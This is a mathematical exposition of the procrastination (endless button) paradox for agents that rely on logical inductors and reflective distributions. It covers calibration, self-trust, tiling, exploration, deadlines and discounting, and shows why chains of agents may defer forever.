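Under the reflective distribution, T had no axioms about the symbol Pr. Here the inductor is a program whose prices T can describe, so each sentence "agent k presses" is decidable, even though L(n) may not be. The derivations also assume that T proves no false existential sentence. Peano arithmetic meets this condition if its axioms are true of the natural numbers.

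### Why the agents stop pressing

1. Suppose infinitely many agents press.
2. Then every L(n) is true, and T proves each one by exhibiting the next press.
3. A fast program can write out the sentences L(1), L(2), L(3) and so on. By provability induction, when a fast program lists one theorem a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. So Pₙ(L(n)) tends to 1.
4. From some day on, Pₙ(L(n)) is therefore at least 1 − ε and nobody presses, which contradicts line 1.

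So only finitely many agents press the button. Let N be the first day from which no agent presses it. Every agent from day N onwards assigns its sentence L(n) a probability of at least 1 − ε, but all of these sentences are false.

A trading argument also shows that the agents press only finitely often. Let ε be 0.01, so that agent n presses only when the price of L(n) is below 0.99. A trader buys L(n) when the price is low, holds at most one share at a time, and waits for a proof that a later agent pressed. Its orders must vary continuously with prices, so it buys up to a full share at 0.99 or less and tapers off to nothing at 0.995. It makes at least 0.005 on each share and never has more than 1 at risk. If the agents pressed infinitely often, its profits would grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

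The derivation for the reflective distribution ruled out doubt in every agent. An inductor learns patterns only in the long run, so the same argument allows any finite number of presses before the agents stop pressing.

### Where the price settles

The price of L(n) can't drift about for ever after day N.

1. Agent n + 1 waits if n is N or later, and T proves that it does. L(n) says that agent n + 1 presses or L(n + 1) holds, so T proves that L(n) and L(n + 1) are equivalent. Step by step, T proves that each L(n) is equivalent to L(N).
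2. An extension of provability induction covers such pairs. If T proves that two sentences are equivalent, one pair for each day, their prices on day n draw together. The gap between Pₙ(L(n)) and Pₙ(L(N)) therefore tends to 0.
3. The price of any single sentence converges as the days pass. Let c be the limit for L(N). Then Pₙ(L(n)) tends to c too.
4. No agent from N onwards presses, so none of these prices is below 1 − ε, and c is at least 1 − ε.
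5. L(N) is a false existential sentence, so T doesn't prove it. By the theorem called non-dogmatism, the limiting price of a sentence that T doesn't prove is below 1. So c is below 1.

With ε = 0.01, the price might settle at 0.995. The agents' behavior has made L(N) undecidable in T, because the price would tend to 1 if T proved L(N) and to 0 if T refuted it.

T refutes "agent n + 1 presses" for every n from N onwards, so the market's price for that sentence on day n correctly tends to 0. The same holds for "some agent presses within the next million days", and for any other computable time limit. *Logical Induction* proves a general version: if a program never halts, the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0 for every computable function f, however fast f grows. This applies here because a program that searches for a press after day N never halts. On a late enough day,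 then, the market prices "somebody will press" at 0.99 or more, and "somebody will press within 2ⁿ days" close to 0.

The limiting prices form a coherent distribution that gives probability 0 to each agent from N onwards pressing the button, but probability c to some agent among them pressing it. This breaks countable additivity, as the reflective distribution did. In the long run, the inductor doesn't make infinitesimal errors about its own prices like those the reflective distribution made about its own values, even if c is exactly 1 − ε, because the prices are rational numbers that anyone can compute.

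"Every agent after agent N waits" is the negation of L(N), so its price tends to 1 − c, which is at most 0.01, even though T proves one case of it after another. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more cases of it, eventually all of them. *Logical Induction* states that its inductor lacks this property, and that no computable method whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can have it. The paper also reports a related impossibility proof by Sawin and Demski.

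The button gives a short proof that no logical inductor has Gaifman's property. Suppose one did. If only finitely many agents pressed, the price of L(N) would tend to 0 for some N, the day-n price of L(n) would also tend to 0, and from some day on every agent would press. If infinitely many agents pressed, the day-n price of L(n) would tend to 1 and pressing would stop. Both cases are contradictory. An agent that generalized from its predecessors' waiting as Gaifman's property requires would press, but no inductor can supply those beliefs.

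### Why calibration does not catch the error

The calibration theorem for logical inductors covers lists of decidable sentences, one for each day, so it does not by itself rule out a price of 0.995 on an endless list of false sentences. Each sentence scores 1 if T proves it and 0 if T refutes it. If the running average of the gap between each day's price and that day's score settles, it settles at 0. If it never settles, it still comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

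From day N onwards, L(n) isn't decidable, so the theorem doesn't apply. If we score these sentences anyway, giving 0 to whatever T doesn't prove, the average gap settles at c. With ε = 0.01, that is a permanent bias of at least 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The theorem therefore needs the condition that the sentences be decidable.

This is because no bet on L(N) ever settles. *Logical Induction* values a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that the theorems listed so far leave open, and these always include some that make L(N) true and some that make it false. Suppose the price is $0.99 and a seller is willing to risk $1. Each share brings in $0.99 and costs $1 if L(N) is true, so the seller risks one cent a share and can sell 100. The seller loses $1 if L(N) is true and gains $99 if it is false. The gain can never exceed $99, because the dollar stays committed.

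If T refuted L(N) after a year, the seller would have $100 free and could sell 10,000 shares of the next such sentence, standing to gain $9,900. Repeating this would bring in arbitrarily large sums, so the market could not keep making the mistake. Spreading the sales over L(N), L(N + 1), L(N + 2) and so on doesn't have the same effect, because T proves these sentences equivalent. They are all one bet, and a seller who sells one share a day runs out of money to risk after 100 days.

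Sellers do stop the price from tending to 1. Suppose a trader sells a share when the price goes above 1/2, another when it goes above 3/4, another above 7/8, and so on. The risks on these sales are less than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to at most $1. If the price tended to 1, the sales would never end, and the trader's gains would be unlimited in the assignments that make L(N) false. That would exploit the market, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. If the price levels off at 0.995 instead, the trader makes only seven sales. A false belief of this kind can therefore last forever at any fixed price below 1.

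### Each agent still trusts the next

*Logical Induction* proves that every logical inductor has self-trust in the long run. This means, roughly, that today's price for a sentence, conditional on its price on some later day being above p, is at least about p. The agents fully satisfy this condition for sentences about the button.

Suppose c = 0.995, p = 0.99, and the later day is tomorrow. All the sentences from L(N) onwards have the same limiting price, c, so by a theorem on the persistence of knowledge, every price of L(n) from day n onwards is close to 0.995 once n is large. Tomorrow's price for L(n) will therefore be above 0.99, and today's market gives that a probability near 1. Self-trust requires today's price for L(n) to be at least about 0.99, and it is about 0.995. The calculation is the same for a day next year or for day 2ⁿ. By a companion theorem, today's price is also close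 to today's expectation of the later price, and here both are about 0.995.

Agent n thus knows that agent n + 1 will be confident that an agent after it will press the button, so agent n shares that confidence and waits. The belief is false, but self-trust only relates the prices on different days to one another, so a constant price of 0.995 satisfies it whether or not the sentence is true.

The agents stop because the market learns from a record of presses, not because of self-trust. The derivation does not use self-trust, and a market that learned from the same record without any beliefs about its own future prices would stop them too.

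An observer outside the chain who knew that nobody presses after day N could condition the inductor on the negation of L(N), because that sentence has a positive limiting price, 0.005 in the example. *Logical Induction* proves that the conditioned prices form a logical inductor for the theory T with the negation of L(N) added as an axiom. The conditioned inductor correctly prices L(n) near 0 on late days.

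But agents who adopted those prices would form a new chain. The new axiom is about agents who used the old prices, while the sentences that matter to the new agents are about agents who use the conditioned ones. The enlarged theory still proves no false existential sentence, because adding a true statement of the form "every agent after N waits" can't make it prove one. The derivation therefore applies again, and the new chain also has a last press.

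### How late the last press can come

A chain of agents needs to press the button only once, and the theorems allow finitely many presses. The theorems describe long-run behavior and imply very little about any particular day.

The inductor that *Logical Induction* constructs gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on each day. On day 1, L(1) may well have price 0 because no trader has bet on it yet. Agent 1 then presses, and a chain that started with agent 1 has met its goal. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Setting every price to 0 for the first thousand days therefore makes the first thousand agents all press, while setting every price to 1 makes none of them press.

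The derivation shows a failure only for chains that start on day N or later. L(n) mentions only the agents after agent n, so a chain that starts on day 5,000 uses the same sentences as one that starts on day 1, and N is the same for both. Starting before day N offers less protection than it seems to, because anyone who meant to rely on an inductor would want to run it for a long time first, and an agent can't check that it comes before day N. T does not prove that no later agent presses.

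A smaller tolerance postpones the last press by an enormous amount. *Logical Induction* gives a quantitative form of non-dogmatism called the Occam bounds. If T doesn't prove a sentence, its limiting probability is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The bound therefore allows a complicated falsehood to get closer to 1 than a simple one.

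Now let many chains share one inductor, and give chain m the tolerance 2^(−m). Chain 10 has a tolerance of about 0.001.

1. Suppose a program could compute, for each m, a day g(m) after which nobody in chain m presses.
2. The sentence "somebody in chain m presses after day g(m)" is then false, and it has a short description, which consists of that program, some fixed text and the number m. The number takes about 2 log₂ m bits, or 20 bits for m = 1,000. Let K be the length of the rest.
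3. By the Occam bounds, the limiting price of the sentence for m = 1,000 is at most 1 − C × 2^(−K−20).
4. All the agents after day g(m) wait, so by the earlier argument the limiting price is at least 1 − 2^(−1,000).
5. Both can hold only if 2^(−1,000) is at least C × 2^(−K−20). C and K don't depend on m, and as m grows the left-hand side shrinks far faster than the right. For every large enough m the two lines contradict each other.

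So no computable function of the tolerance gives a day by which the pressing is sure to be over. The same argument works when g(m) is a fixed date. For a chain that starts on day 1,000,000, every sufficiently small tolerance of this kind leads some agent after that day to press. Under the reflective distribution, by contrast, the agents waited at every tolerance, even zero. This difference is hard to use, because the theorem establishes only that C exists, not whether a tolerance of one in a million is small enough.

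### When the tolerance shrinks to zero

Instead of fixing one small tolerance in advance, one can again let it fall along the chain, so that agent n has tolerance 1/n.

1. Suppose only finitely many agents press, and let N again be the first day from which nobody does.
2. From day N onwards, Pₙ(L(n)) is at least 1 − 1/n, so it tends to 1.
3. As before, T proves that L(n) is equivalent to L(N) for each n from N onwards, so the price of L(N) also tends to 1.
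4. L(N) is false, so T doesn't prove it, and by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below 1. This contradicts line 3.

So infinitely many agents press, and the goal is met whatever day the chain starts on. Every L(n) is true and provable in T. By provability induction their prices tend to 1, so the agents are right to grow more confident. But their confidence repeatedly falls short of the rising standard for waiting. For example, a price of 1 − 2/n on day n tends to 1 but is always too low for agent n to wait.

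Under the reflective distribution, the same change only made the agents certain of a false sentence. An inductor can't become certain in this way, because sellers with a limited budget would exploit a price that tended to 1 on a sentence that T doesn't prove. The argument works for any computable tolerance that tends to 0, however slowly, not just 1/n, and it also works for a tolerance of exactly 0. If the tolerance stops shrinking at some positive value, even one in a billion, the agents eventually stop pressing.

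The assumption that T proves no false existential sentences matters more with a shrinking tolerance than with a fixed one. If it failed with a fixed tolerance, the agents would still wait, but the price could tend to 1. With a shrinking tolerance, a false theorem L(N) would remove the contradiction in line 4, and the agents could then wait for ever, as the agents that trust by proof do.

Each wait between presses is finite. For any given inductor and computable tolerance, its length is a computable function of the starting day, because a program can run the inductor forward until some agent presses. The theorems give no bound on the wait in advance, and no single bound could hold for all inductors, since one whose prices are all 1 for the first million days is still a logical inductor and none of its first million agents presses. The theorems are also compatible with every agent after some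 day pressing, and they set no limit on how far apart the presses can be.

An agent also needs a reason to adopt a shrinking tolerance. If the penalty for pressing falls as 1/n, the payoffs provide one. If the penalty stays at 0.01, an agent that sees a price of 0.995 expects 0.995 from waiting and 0.99 from pressing. To press under a stricter tolerance, it has to give up 0.005 by its own estimate, every time, because of an argument that its prices don't reflect.

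## From trusting beliefs to delegating decisions

The threshold rule compares the probability an agent assigns to L(n) with 1 − ε, the value of pressing, which the problem statement gives. In most decisions, neither option has a known value. An agent that can do a task itself or leave it to a successor has to estimate the value of both options, and it only observes the result of the one it chooses. It also needs to trust more than the successor's probabilities, because a successor with accurate beliefs may still act in ways the agent would want to prevent.

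*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example of such a conflict. An agent can take 5 or 10, and it learns a random bit b that a powerful predictor does not know. If b = 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100, provided the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b = 0. Before learning b, the agent's best plan is to take the 5 when b = 0 and the 10 when b = 1, which yields 57.5 on average. But an agent that has learned that b = 0 can no longer get the reward, so it takes the 10. The agent therefore always takes the 10 and gets 10 on average. The later agent knows more than the earlier one and has no false beliefs, yet the earlier one would gain by rewriting it.

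### How far the theorems on later expectations reach

Logical inductors also assign expected values to quantities that T can define, such as a payoff between 0 and 1. In the long run, an inductor's current expected value for a quantity matches the value it expects to assign on later days, and the same holds for its prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, points out that a reasoner could satisfy this condition without trusting its future beliefs.

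For example, suppose that today's price for a sentence φ is 0.5, and that tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Tomorrow's average price then equals today's price. But the reasoner might also believe that φ is true exactly if tomorrow's price is 0.1, so that its future self will give φ a low price if φ is true and a high price if φ is false.

A stronger theorem in *Logical Induction* rules this out. Under this theorem, the expectations of φ and of its later price must still match in the long run when both quantities are multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the later prices. In the example, let the weight be 1 if tomorrow's price is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.1. Today's expectation of φ times the weight is 0, because φ is false whenever the weight is 1. Today's expectation of tomorrow's price times the weight is 0.45. These don't match, so a logical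 inductor can't go on holding such beliefs. The self-trust theorem covers similar cases.

The weight can also represent a successor's decision, with a value of 1 if agent n + 1's prices lead it to wait, 0 if they lead it to press, and a narrow slope in between to keep it continuous. In the cases where agent n + 1 waits, agent n's estimate of the payoff then agrees on average with the estimate it expects agent n + 1 to have. If agent n + 1 waits only when it expects at least 0.99, agent n also expects at least about 0.99 in those cases, so it can trust its successor's decision to wait.

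This only works if agent n gives the decision a substantial probability. Getting an estimate for the cases where agent n + 1 waits requires dividing both sides by the expected weight, which magnifies any mismatch between them. With a mismatch of 0.001, the two estimates differ by 0.002 if the expected weight is 0.5, but they can differ by 1, the entire range of payoffs, if the weight is 0.001. The mismatch tends to 0 over time, but the probability of the decision may tend to 0 faster.

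### An agent that almost always defers

This gap can mislead an agent even when its payoffs are easy to observe. Suppose an agent gets a new button every day and sees its payoff every evening. If it presses, it gets 0.99. If it waits, a successor decides, and the agent gets 1 if the successor presses and 0 otherwise. The successor presses on 40 per cent of days, in no pattern that the market can find, so waiting is worth 0.4 and the agent should always press. The agent chooses the action with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it.

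1. For every day, T proves "if the agent presses, its payoff is 0.99". By provability induction, the day-n price of this sentence tends to 1, so the price of "the agent presses and gets nothing" tends to 0.
2. If the agent almost always waits, the price of "the agent presses" also tends to 0. Suppose that on some day it is 0.001, and the price of "the agent presses and gets nothing" is 0.0007.
3. Conditional on pressing, the probability of getting nothing is then 0.0007/0.001 = 0.7, and the expected payoff is 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.3.
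4. The estimate for waiting is 0.4, so the agent waits.

Every price in this calculation is within 0.001 of the truth, but the estimate for pressing is too low by about 0.69, and the agent never discovers this error because it waits.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how a market can sustain such an estimate. Its agent chooses between 5 and 10 and receives the amount it chooses. A trader that starts with most of the market's wealth uses conditional contracts to hold down the estimate for taking the 10. These contracts are void if their condition is false. The agent takes the 5, so the contracts about the 10 are void and the trader gets its money back. Its bets about the 5 were accurate, so it can do the same the next day. Some logical inductors contain such a trader, and an agent that uses one of them keeps choosing the 5.

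A reader of the post proposed making the inductor's prices consistent with propositional logic and giving probability 1 to everything already proved. With the daily button, "the agent presses and gets nothing" then has probability 0, so the estimate for pressing is 0.99 and the agent presses. The threshold rule has the same effect because it uses 1 − ε directly. But the reader noted that the interesting problems are those where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to. An agent that always presses has no such proof about a complicated successor it never uses, and its estimate for waiting could be just as wrong.

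Exploration is a more general fix. The agent takes each action at random a small fraction of the time, so the contracts about that action are not always void. If the agent presses at random on one day in 100, anyone who bought the pressing contract at 0.3 receives 0.99 on those days. The wealthy trader who sold it loses 0.69 a share and eventually runs out of money.

The rate of exploration can fall to 0, but not too fast. The theorems on unbiased prices in *Logical Induction* require the weights on the relevant days to add up to infinity. If the agent presses on day n with probability 1/n, the expected number of presses is about 14 in the first million days and grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², the expected number over all time is less than two, and the theorems no longer apply.

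Exploration also changes the endless button problem. If every agent presses at random with probability 0.01, infinitely many agents press, so the others are right to wait. The chain meets its goal whatever the agents believe, because an agent that waits relies on its successors' randomness rather than their judgment.

In other tasks random actions may do much more harm, since a single one can be disastrous. They can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the 5, and the predictor can't foresee when it will explore. When the agent takes the 10 at random, the prediction doesn't change, so the 10 looks better. The agent learns to take the 10 almost always and loses the large reward.

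### Agents that keep their own design

A design tiles if an agent that has it doesn't want to change it in its successors. Little has been published on tiling for agents that use logical inductors. In its 2026 description of Abram Demski's stream, the research training program MATS still referred to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

Tiling doesn't guarantee that a task gets done. In the chain where the probability assigned to L(n) settles at 0.995, each agent accepts a successor exactly like itself, so the design lasts forever but no agent presses the button.

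*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* argues that, under four main assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected payoff will always choose successors that do the same.

1. The agent expects the same payoff from "whatever action I take" as from the specific action it will in fact take.
2. The environment is fair, which means that it rewards actions and not the way the agent chose them.
3. The agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and copy it. Otherwise it might want to hand over to a program that remembers the steps of a dance better than it does.
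4. The agent's estimate given some event matches the estimate it expects to have later, given the same event.

The argument works one step at a time. If a rival program would do well, the agent can copy its next action and keep its own design, so it never gains by handing over to the rival. The author acknowledges in the post that the fourth assumption is false in general. A reader objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. The author replied that the assumption is needed only for events settled by the day in question, such as the agent's own action, but later became less confident of it.

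Logical inductors satisfy such equalities only in the limit, and the argument fails if the agent explores. But if the agent doesn't explore, its estimates for actions it doesn't take can be arbitrary. The author mentions the procrastination paradox and is "unsure what this does" on it.

Small errors also limit how far ahead an agent can trust itself. If each step adds an error of 1/n on day n, ten steps add 10/n, which tends to 0, but n steps always add 1. So a proof that goes through the steps one by one may cover only a fixed number of them. Such proofs are also easier if the payoff is continuous, meaning that a long enough run of actions determines it to any desired precision. The button payoff isn't continuous, because after a million waits it can still be either 0 or 1.

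**Updateless agents.** Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which judges every response by the agent's original probabilities, as if the agent were choosing in advance how to respond. Such an agent follows the plan worth 57.5 in the example with the bit b. Their strongest theorem shows that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One assumption is that rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as giving that response. Another is that each rewriting changes only one response and can't force further rewriting. A third is that the agent knows its own decision rule.

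The other two assumptions are harder to justify. One is that the agent never fails to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above 2/3 to its other choice being red, it also chooses red, though it would do better to commit itself to green. The final assumption is that the agent expects its rule to achieve the best available payoff before it knows which action the rule will select. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

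They don't discuss endless deferral, and their definitions exclude loops of self-modification that never settle. They also say that an agent can't learn how good an infinite chain of self-modifications is, because it doesn't observe the consequences at any finite time. The same is true of an agent in the endless button problem. They suggest Christiano's distribution for handling the agent's beliefs about its own expectations, but agents that use it never press the button.

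Applying the theory to logical inductors is harder still, because an updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, and those of a logical inductor are almost arbitrary. Also, a sentence listing all of tomorrow's prices is too long for today's market to price. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of the decision theory for logical inductors, but no tiling theorem.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished construction, which Demski and colleagues describe, assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on tomorrow's price list. For example, if tomorrow's price for φ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, today's must be the average, 0.6. The construction requires prices to be consistent with propositional logic, but it still allows an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Demski and colleagues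 conjecture that further conditions would yield a tiling theorem.

According to *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski's follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* allows for every action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. The earlier theorems treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects were certain. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement.

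*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) covers choice by agents that can't carry out every relevant computation. In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a payoff. If it promises more than the agent expects, the agent has to keep testing it until the record shows that the promise was false. The agent's estimates also can't exceed its actual payoffs on average in the long run.

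This closes the gap for the daily button. The hypothesis "press, and get 0.98" passes every test, so the agent must come to expect at least 0.98. Waiting yields only 0.4 on average, so the agent has to press on at least 98 per cent of days to achieve 0.98. But this requires the agent to see its payoff after each choice, and in the endless chain no agent ever observes that the button will never be pressed.

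*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* combines this theory with the theorem for updateless agents. The note is unsigned and undated, so its proofs call for caution. It claims that the agent's preference for rewriting itself tends to 0 on average over time. The version with the fewest assumptions about the environment requires the agent to try every combination of options infinitely often, at a rate that falls to 0. The note assumes finitely many options, observable payoffs and a successor that uses the same inductor, and it leaves open the case of successors with their own inductors. Its results don't cover a payoff that never arrives, and it doesn't mention endless deferral.

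*Working through a small tiling result* returns to trust by proof. Its program must accept chocolate whenever someone offers it, and accept only successors that will keep doing so. If the program demands a proof that every future chain of successors will accept chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting a copy of itself. The post instead defines a program as good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. The program can prove that it meets this requirement, so it can accept a copy of itself.

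Accepting chocolate is a goal for every step, and the post doesn't consider goals that need to be met only once. The same idea fails for one such goal, pressing the button. In this case, agent n counts as good if it presses the button or if T proves that agent n + 1 is good, and each agent waits exactly when such a proof exists.

1. Either agent n presses, or T proves that agent n + 1 is good. In both cases agent n is good, and T can prove this for every n.
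2. So T proves that agent n + 1 is good, and agent n waits. The same holds for every agent, and nobody presses.

T proves nothing false here. The mistake, as with the program B(i) in the oracle version, is to take "agent n is good" to mean that somebody will press the button.

When asked about probabilistic evidence, the post's author replied that distributions based on logical inductors could still be "ungrounded", because the theory guarantees only that such disturbances are finite over the whole infinite run. This may be enough for sentences that T eventually settles, but T may never settle L(n).

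## Deadlines, discounting and successors that can fail

All the failures so far need a chain of agents that never ends. A reader of Taylor's post on reflective oracles objected that agents don't seem able to defer to their successors forever in real life, and asked for a finite setting in which deferring leads to bad actions. The reader also pointed out that similar paradoxes arise whenever agents can wait as long as they want, so the infinity might be the cause.

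The reader also gave the best answer they knew, which they credited to Soares. Soares's argument is that even in the infinite case, a person can see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. Rules of reasoning that don't lead to this conclusion fail to capture how people think about infinite situations, which is a reason to doubt an AI that follows them. The reader understood this argument but still found the paradox hard to take seriously.

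### A chain with a last agent

Suppose there are only agents 0 to 100, and T proves this. No agent comes after agent 100, so T refutes L(100). The rest of the argument follows with a reflective distribution and ε = 0.01.

1. By coherence, P(L(100)) = 0, so agent 100 presses.
2. By reflection, P gives probability 1 to "Pr(L(100)) < 0.99", and therefore to agent 100 pressing.
3. Agent 100 comes after all the others, so P(L(0)), P(L(1)) and so on up to P(L(99)) are all 1. Agents 0 to 99 wait.

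There is no agent 101, so b(101) is 0 and agent 100 must press. Then b(100) is 1, which is above 0.99, so every earlier agent waits. Every agent's belief is true, and no one presses until the last possible moment. Oracle agents with the same penalty do the same.

A deadline doesn't prevent procrastination if the agents use a theory that proves its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, such a theory proves every statement, including that some agent after agent 100 presses the button. If agent 100 finds this proof, it waits too.

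The theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about a single finite chain, because they allow any prices on the first hundred days. But suppose a new chain of 100 agents starts every 100 days.

1. For the last agent of each chain, the sentence "a later agent in this chain presses" is false, and T refutes it. Provability induction also covers refutable sentences, whose prices tend to 0. From some chain onwards, every last agent therefore presses.
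2. For the other agents in those chains, the sentence is true, and T proves it by running the last agent. Its price tends to 1, so from some later chain onwards all of them wait.

At most finitely many chains fail.

For a deadline to work, the agents have to know where the chain ends. Suppose the real chain ends at agent 100, but T implies only that it ends at some agent. A reflective distribution can then give probability 0 to the chain ending at any ordinary number, including 100, and put all its weight on a nonstandard end. (The 2013 existence theorem covers this case, because one can add to T the axioms that the last agent's number is above 0, above 1, above 2 and so on.) The derivation for the endless chain then applies without change, and agents 0 to 100 all wait, since even agent 100 doesn't know it is the last. So a commenter's reply that in a finite universe somebody eventually presses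 isn't quite enough.

### A deadline that moves

An endless chain of agents can also have deadlines. Let f be a computable function with f(n) larger than n, such as n + 100, and let D(n) be the sentence "some agent from n + 1 to f(n) presses the button". Agent n now presses if it assigns D(n) a probability below 1 − ε. Later agents have later deadlines, so no agent is the last.

With the open-ended sentence L(n), agents that consult a logical inductor eventually stop pressing. With D(n) they never stop.

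1. Suppose nobody presses from agent N onwards.
2. Then D(n) is false for every n from N onwards, and T refutes it by running the agents from n + 1 to f(n).
3. By provability induction, the price of D(n) on day n tends to 0.
4. From some day on the price is below 1 − ε, so the agents press, which contradicts line 1.

So infinitely many agents press the button, for any computable function f. A trader who sold shares in a false open-ended sentence L(N) never got the committed dollar back, but T settles the bet on D(n), so the trader can use the money again.

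The calibration theorem now applies because every D(n) is decidable. If infinitely many agents wait with a price clearly above 0.99, the share of them that see a press before their deadline returns infinitely often to about 0.99 or more. The theorems still don't determine when the first press comes.

Oracle agents do better because the program that stands for D(i) can run A(i+1) to A(f(i)). Each of these agents asks the oracle a question and halts, so the program's output has the true probability of a press in that stretch. If this probability is below 0.99, agent i must press, so either way the chance of a press from agent i to agent f(i) is at least 0.99. The same holds for each later stretch, so somebody presses with probability 1.

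**The reflective distribution with a deadline of one step.** Let f(n) = n + 1, so that agent n considers only whether the next agent will press. T proves that Press(n) is equivalent to "Pr(Press(n + 1)) < 0.99", and there are three cases.

- If P(Press(n + 1)) is below 0.99, agent n presses, and by reflection P(Press(n)) = 1.
- If P(Press(n + 1)) is above 0.99, agent n waits, and P(Press(n)) = 0.
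- If P(Press(n + 1)) is exactly 0.99, agent n waits, but reflection doesn't settle whether Pr(Press(n + 1)) is slightly below 0.99, so P(Press(n)) can have any value.

One solution gives the even-numbered agents probability 1 of pressing and the odd-numbered ones probability 0. These beliefs are true, and every second agent presses. Another solution gives every agent probability exactly 0.99 of pressing, and then nobody presses. An oracle also allows 0.99 for every agent, but there each agent does press with probability 0.99.

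These equations cover only the sentences about the button, but P must also assign probabilities to all the others. The fixed-point argument used earlier for the infinitesimal error shows that the solution in which nobody presses extends to a full reflective distribution. This distribution again mixes two kinds of models in the proportion 99 to 1. In the first kind, every Pr(Press(n)) is slightly below 0.99, so all the agents press. In the second, every Pr(Press(n)) is exactly 0.99, and none of them press.

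The argument works for any f, so a deadline alone doesn't make these agents press. A deadline does remove the other mistake, in which P assigned its probability to a press by an agent with a nonstandard number. D(n) mentions only finitely many ordinary agents, and if each of them has probability 0 of pressing, D(n) has probability 0 too.

The exact tie remains, but we can handle it by having an agent press when its probability for D(n) is 0.99 or less, instead of only when it is below 0.99.

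1. Suppose nobody presses from agent N onwards. Then P(D(n)) is above 0.99 for every n from N onwards.
2. By reflection, P is certain that Pr(D(n)) is above 0.99, so P(Press(n)) = 0 for all these agents.
3. D(N) is then a claim about finitely many agents, each with probability 0 of pressing. By coherence P(D(N)) = 0, which contradicts line 1.

With both changes infinitely many agents press, whichever reflective distribution they use. For the open-ended L(n), the new tie-breaking rule guaranteed nothing.

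Agents that trust by proof can also use a deadline, even one whose length they don't know. In Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, an agent must prove that its action has no bad consequences within the next κ steps, where κ is a constant on which it can't prove any upper limit. The scheme relies on parent and child acting at different times, so the parent doesn't have to trust the child's proofs about exactly the same stretch of time. Researchers regard it as a partial solution.

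As with the shrinking tolerance, an agent that wants the button pressed, no matter when, has no reason of its own to adopt a deadline, because it can still estimate that waiting is worth more than pressing. A discount on late presses changes what the agent wants, so it estimates that pressing is worth more.

### Discounting late presses

Let a press by agent n be worth γⁿ, with γ = 0.99. Relative to agent n's turn, a press is worth 1 now, 0.99 one step later and 0.9801 two steps later. Pressing now carries the usual penalty ε.

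If ε is below 0.01, the agent's beliefs about its successors don't affect its choice. With ε = 0.005, pressing is worth 0.995, while waiting is worth at most 0.99 even if the next agent is certain to press. Agent 0 therefore presses at once, whether it uses an oracle or any reflective distribution. An inductor's estimates stay within the 0.99 limit only in the long run, so the conclusion holds for its agents from some day onwards.

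A larger penalty for pressing lets agents delegate again, but only for a while. With ε = 0.05, pressing now is worth 0.95. A press five steps later is worth about 0.951 and a press six steps later about 0.941, so waiting is better only if somebody is likely to press within five steps.

Discounting also removes the value of a press by a nonstandard agent. If P gives probability 1 both to somebody pressing and to none of the next 1,000 agents pressing, waiting is worth at most 0.99 to the power 1,001, or about 0.00004. An exact tie is still possible, because each agent can give probability 95/99 to the next agent pressing. Waiting is then worth exactly 0.95, the same as pressing, and nobody presses. As before, having agents press at ties removes this case.

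Discounting makes up for the oracle version's lack of a base case. Suppose B(i) tosses an extra coin and continues to B(i+1) with probability 0.99. The equation becomes b(i) = a(i) + (1 − a(i)) × 0.99 × b(i+1). If nobody ever pressed, b(0) would equal 0.99 to the power k times b(k), for every k. The only value that satisfies this is 0, whereas any constant satisfied the old equation, and the agents must press when the value is 0.

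A logical inductor estimates the discounted payoff of waiting, and T can prove ever tighter bounds on that payoff. If agents stopped pressing, T would prove on each later day n that nobody presses in the next n steps, so waiting is worth less than 0.99^n. The inductor's estimates would then tend to 0, and agents would start pressing again.

Fallenstein and Soares use a discount to help agents that trust by proof. In Fallenstein's infinite sequence of sound theories, each theory trusts the next only on claims that something holds at every time. This excludes the claim that somebody presses the button at some time.

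In Fallenstein and Soares's set-up, each time step yields a reward between 0 and 1, and the discounted rewards add up to a finite total. To approve an action, the agent must prove that it earns at least as much as the default. Fallenstein and Soares turn this comparison of infinite sums into a claim about every pair of finite times. The discounted reward the action has earned by the first time, plus the most that could be earned afterwards, must be at least what the default has earned by the second. Checking each pair is a finite calculation, provided the rewards and discount factors are computable rational numbers.

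For the button, a false claim that waiting is worth at least 0.95 can be recognized as false after five steps without a press, because a press at the sixth step is worth less than that. Since the theories are sound, no agent can prove such a false claim. If nobody ever pressed, waiting would be worth 0, so no agent could prove that waiting is as good as pressing, and every agent would press. These agents can therefore trust a successor of the same kind without waiting forever.

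Fallenstein similarly proposed allowing only continuous payoffs for reflective oracles and then trying to prove that the agents act optimally. Taylor thought such a proof was probably possible but wasn't sure that continuity is what we want. She asked whether a flourishing civilization that ends at some time t could ever be nearly as good as one that lasts forever.

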